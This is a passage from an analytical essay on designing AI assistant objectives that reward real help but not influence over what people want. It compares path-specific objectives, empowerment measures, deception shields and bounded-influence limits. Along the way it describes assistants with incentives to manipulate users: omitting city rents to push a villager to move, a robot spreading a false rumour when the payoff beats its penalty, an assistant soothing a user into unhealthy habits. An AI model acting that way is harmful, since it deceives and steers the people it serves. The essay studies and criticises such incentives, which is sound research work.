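| What the assistant does | Real gain (bits) | Gain under the full cut | Other help that the full cut credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the language | 2 | 0 | A phone that translates |
| Warns about the gas | 2 | 0 | Closing the valve |
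| Helps break the smoking habit | 0.94 | 0 | A cigarette tin that nobody can open absent-mindedly |
| Persuades the villager to want more | 1.2 | 0 | A bus to the next village |

The second premise holds in every row. In the calculation for the gas leak, the man still believes the air is safe, so he lights the stove whether or not the assistant speaks.

Making the warning the default action would make things worse. The score would then be calculated as if the man knew about the leak, whatever the assistant actually did. The assistant would get 2 bits whether it warned him, closed the valve or did nothing.

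The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the last column shows that an assistant can often help without changing anyone's mind. But these substitutes have limits, since a chatbot, for example, can't close a valve. If an assistant closes it without telling the man, he may find that his stove doesn't work and open the valve again. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes he never notices that the gas is off. Throwing away the smoker's cigarettes leaves her only one possible evening, which scores 0 bits, slightly worse than leaving her alone.

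Heitzig and Potham suggest that having a robot assume it might someday start acting at random could make people less dependent on it. A robot that had been translating for the woman would then have a reason to teach her the language. Under the full cut, it would still have no reason to teach her, because the assumption lowers the value of translating without raising the value of lessons.

The third premise considers only the objective. A company can add a rule that the assistant must report gas leaks, and a language model trained on human writing may warn people without being rewarded for it. But an assistant with no other source of good behaviour would be unhelpful. Heitzig and Potham expect, but don't prove, that a robot maximizing their measure would provide useful information and teach useful skills. The full cut would remove its reason to do either.

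So the argument succeeds against an assistant that has only this objective. Whether that is a fault depends on the case. Most people would want the assistant to have a reason to give the lessons, the warning and the help with smoking, but in the villager's case the designer hoped for a gain of zero.

### Protecting wants but not skills or facts

The simplest way to separate help from influence is the one in the kitchen example, which protects preferences but lets beliefs affect the score. Skills can be treated like beliefs, because an assistant can improve both by standards that don't require anyone to rank ways of life. The woman either can or can't make herself understood at the pharmacy, and the gas either is or isn't leaking. If the designer credits only true beliefs, the assistant gets no credit for convincing people of lies.

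But true beliefs also change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. Suppose a student wants to study law because she thinks lawyers spend most of their time in court. The assistant shows her a typical lawyer's diary, and she decides to become a teacher instead. Under an objective that holds her original wants fixed, the assistant would keep preparing her for law school, even though her preference for law came from a mistake.

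The designer could protect only the deeper preferences. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. If the student values performing in front of people, the designer can hold that value fixed and let her choice of career depend on what she learns about careers.

This handles the student well but lets the assistant influence the villager again. It can keep truthfully describing the wages, concerts and hospitals until the villager decides to move, without changing the villager's values. The assistant also chooses which facts to mention, and it has no incentive to mention the rent.

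Learning a skill raises the same difficulty as tasting risotto did, because it can change what a person wants. Someone who learns Italian may start wanting to live in Italy. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

### Judging how the assistant changes a mind

Another approach allows reasons and evidence but not deception or pressure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it is harmful. A path-specific objective addresses the incentive. They describe it as hiding the incentive instead of removing it, because the system optimizes with an inaccurate model in which its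 outputs don't affect parts of the user's mind.

They rely mainly on covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A system persuades someone who is aware of its influence and meaningfully assents to it, coerces someone who is aware but doesn't assent, and manipulates someone who isn't aware. This agrees with ordinary judgment about most teaching and advice. It also doesn't condemn software that chooses maths exercises to improve students' knowledge, whereas stricter proposals that treat all intentional influence as manipulation would.

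A path-specific objective could in principle make this kind of distinction, because it specifies which causal paths count, not just which variables. The designer would draw one node in the causal diagram for the reasons the assistant gives and another for its tone, then count only the effects of the reasons. The objective would score the assistant on how people would have responded to the same reasons in a default tone, so the assistant would gain nothing by pleading or bullying.

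The assistant would also gain nothing by shouting a warning about a gas leak. Suppose 60% of people leave the house when it mentions the leak in a flat voice, and 95% leave when it shouts. The objective scores both warnings at 60%, even though the urgency is a legitimate part of the warning, since it helps people grasp how little time they have. Carroll and colleagues give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give smokers no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative.

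Reasons can also mislead when the tone is neutral. As Carroll and colleagues observe, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. The assistant that doesn't mention city rents does something similar.

A precise definition of deception catches some of these cases. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* takes one from earlier work by Francis Rhys Ward, one of its authors, and others. An agent deceives someone about a proposition if

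- the agent intentionally causes that person's decision;
- the person has a false belief about the proposition; and
- the agent does not believe the proposition.

In this sense, someone believes a proposition if they act as though they had observed it to be true and would have acted differently if they had observed it to be false.

The researchers used the definition to build a shield, a check that lets an agent adopt a better-performing policy only if the policy isn't deceptive. They tested it in a game where one player knows which of three numbers is correct and reports a number to the other, who then bets on one. The informed player earns something when the bet is right, but in 10% of rounds it can earn more if the other player bets on the next number up. The other player still does best to trust the reports, because they are usually true. A path-specific agent had learned nothing in this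 game, but the shielded agent learned to report the number honestly every time.

That is encouraging, because the shield removed the lies and kept the help. But the game has a single step, the researchers held the second player's behaviour fixed, and the program tested every possible situation, which nobody could do for a conversation. Someone also has to tell the program which proposition to check. The talk of plane crashes may count as deception if the proposition is "this flight is unusually dangerous", but not if it is "a plane crashed last week", which is true. And a month of complaints about a village that really is dull may involve no false belief.

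Openness about the assistant's aims would help, but perhaps only partly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them, and cites an experiment in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The villager's assistant could fall outside this definition by announcing that it scores higher when people move to cities, but it could still begin the month of complaints. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

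Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that few people understand how the systems they use work, and that asking them whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

### Asking the person

Unlike the villager, the smoker asked for help. Carroll and colleagues consider asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they will want or do. A social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and check afterwards whether they approve of any change. An empowering assistant could apply the same idea by treating a habit as unprotected once the person has asked for help with it. The smoker's assistant would then earn 0.94 bits for breaking her habit.

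The request itself would need protection from the assistant's influence, because an assistant that gets extra credit when people ask for help gains by talking them into asking. The designer can prevent this by using the requests a person would have made under the default action, but must then predict those requests.

A request also doesn't settle how the assistant may help. Once the habit is unprotected, the assistant could break it with frightening lies about next week's X-ray. People can also take their requests back. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but an assistant that agrees is little help against temptation.

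### Penalizing false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on false beliefs that applies only to the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model of human behaviour predicts. They hope it would discourage the robot from lying about what others will do and encourage it to share its model with people.

The ten families avoid overfishing because of a rumour that their neighbours report it. Suppose each family thinks there is a 90% chance that a neighbour would report it, while the robot correctly puts the chance at zero. Heitzig and Potham propose a "Shannon divergence" penalty but give no formula. If they mean the common Jensen–Shannon version, the penalty is about 0.76 bits per family, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. The robot will still spread the rumour if the fish are worth more than the penalty.

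The penalty has an advantage over the full cut because it gives the robot a reason to tell people things. However, it doesn't help the man with the gas leak, because his mistake isn't about how anyone will behave. It would also penalize a robot for helping organize a surprise party.

A designer could extend the penalty to all false beliefs. The assistant would then gain by correcting trivial mistakes as well as dangerous ones, and someone would have to decide how much each belief matters. More seriously, the penalty measures distance from the assistant's model, not from the truth. An assistant that wrongly thought the neighbours were thieves would gain by convincing everyone of it. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

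### Steering how preferences develop

All these proposals try to keep the assistant out of the business of shaping wants. Kanwal and Tran argue that this is impossible, because every system that people use regularly affects what they come to want. They give up on any guarantee of neutrality and propose to govern the influence instead. The system would maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change the person:

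- **Inner coherence:** the layers of a person's preferences should not conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person should approve of how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the system may shift preferences only so far and so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that shape preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

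This gives the assistant a reason to teach, warn and advise whenever doing so improves a person's life. The fourth limit alone would let it stay silent about the gas, because silence doesn't make the man any more mistaken, but the assistant has a reason to warn him because his well-being is at stake.

Some of the limits are easier to satisfy than they should be. In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her cravings no longer conflict with her commitments, so she is more coherent, and she endorses the outcome when she looks back. Kanwal and Tran would want her eating habits to adjust to her deeper commitments, but their formula for coherence measures only how much the layers disagree. Giving up the commitment therefore raises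 her coherence as much as giving up the fast food would.

Bounded influence would have to protect her, along with a good estimate of her well-being. The main limit is

Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

Here θₜ is the person's preference state at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is a reference policy, E is an average over what might happen under each policy, d is a distance and B is a budget. A second limit caps the distance at each step. The reference policy need not be inaction. For a system that teaches, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the reference, which would easily allow the language lessons.

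The formula has two odd consequences. First, it adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change uses much more of the budget than a brief one of the same size. If each step is a month, a shift of 0.05 that lasts two years uses 1.2, the same as a shift of 0.6 that wears off after two months. The cap might forbid the larger shift, but a modest, permanent love of Italian and a short-lived obsession with it would use the same amount of the budget. Second, the formula compares averages. Suppose political views lie on a scale, and a system turns a moderate into a fanatic of the left or of the right with equal probability. The average stays in the middle, so this uses none of the budget.

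These problems look fixable, for instance by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. *Constructive Alignment* is a sketch without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the distances, budgets and reference policy open. They also acknowledge that comparing against non-intervention fails when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. An assistant might then have to intervene to preserve the person's agency.

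### Wants that deprivation has shaped

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and to the position of women. People who have had little for a long time may say they are content with it, so their contentment is poor evidence of how well they are doing. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholarship that makes similar claims about preferences for work, care and obedience.

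Such cases cause problems for any objective that holds people's wants fixed. Suppose a college with four courses has never admitted women, and two women who live nearby stay at home. One has always resented being excluded and, given the chance, would be equally likely to take any of the four courses or stay at home. The other decided long ago that college is not for people like her, and would never apply. The assistant can persuade the college to admit one of them.

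A place for the first woman is worth log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of effective empowerment with the full cut. A place for the second is worth nothing, because the score is based on her old habits, under which she never applies. The assistant will therefore help the first woman, whom exclusion affected less. It takes the second woman's resignation as given when judging what is useful to her, though it has no incentive to keep her resigned.

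Goal-attainment power does better because it counts goals whether or not anyone has them. Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from Sen's view that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do. If both women would succeed once they tried, each gains 2.32 bits from admission. Deprivation can still lower the score by damaging confidence. If self-doubt reduces the second woman's chance of completing each course to 50%, her gain is log₂(1 + 4 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. The full cut gives the assistant no credit for encouraging her.

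One might argue that an assistant shouldn't encourage her to apply, because it has no standing to correct her wants, even if injustice produced them. A friend or teacher who urges her to apply knows her, shares some of the consequences and has to face her if it goes badly. An assistant is a company's product that she didn't choose to change what she wants, and the same system may be urging a million other people in the same direction. It might also be wrong about her. Elster distinguished the fox, who stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, from someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less, and from the outside a contented villager could be either.

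This seems right about persuasion, particularly when it is driven by a score that favours bigger cities. It is less convincing as a defence of leaving everything as it is. An assistant that allocates help according to people's resigned habits is already taking a side, and the woman has no more say in that than she would in a lecture. It would be better for the assistant to get the college to admit her, make sure she knows, and answer her questions honestly, then leave it to her and her friends to work out what she wants. Goal-attainment power supports the first of these steps even with the full cut, but it supports the other two only if the designer lets some beliefs count.

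### Who decides what is off limits

Proposition 1 holds whichever beliefs the designer protects, so it doesn't establish which ones should be protected. If the designer protects none, the result is the ordinary objective, and if the designer protects everything people know, the assistant has no reason to mention the gas.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore list the choice of delicate state among their method's limitations and call it "a complicated ethical decision". In their experiment, a recommender can influence both users' interests and their loyalty, and both affect how many clicks it gets, so the causal diagram doesn't show which of them should count as delicate. The researchers protected only the interests because they approve of loyalty earned through good service. A company that sells subscriptions would agree with that choice, but the parents of a teenager who stays up late scrolling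 might not.

Choosing a default action involves a similar judgment. Carroll and colleagues ask what we should think if people would have become more polarized, or moved left or right, without the system. A designer who uses that natural drift as the standard takes a position on whether it is acceptable, even if the drift appears in the code only as a baseline.

Someone other than the assistant has to make these choices before training, because the assistant would score higher with fewer protections. At present the company that builds the assistant makes them by default. Carroll and colleagues warn that platforms have conflicts of interest with some of their users' meta-preferences, and they recommend outside audits and more democratic control. Each person has the best claim to decide about their own habits and skills, as the smoker did. But some protections shouldn't depend on one person's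 consent. For example, a man may not care to hear about gas leaks, but a leak could also endanger the neighbours who share his building.
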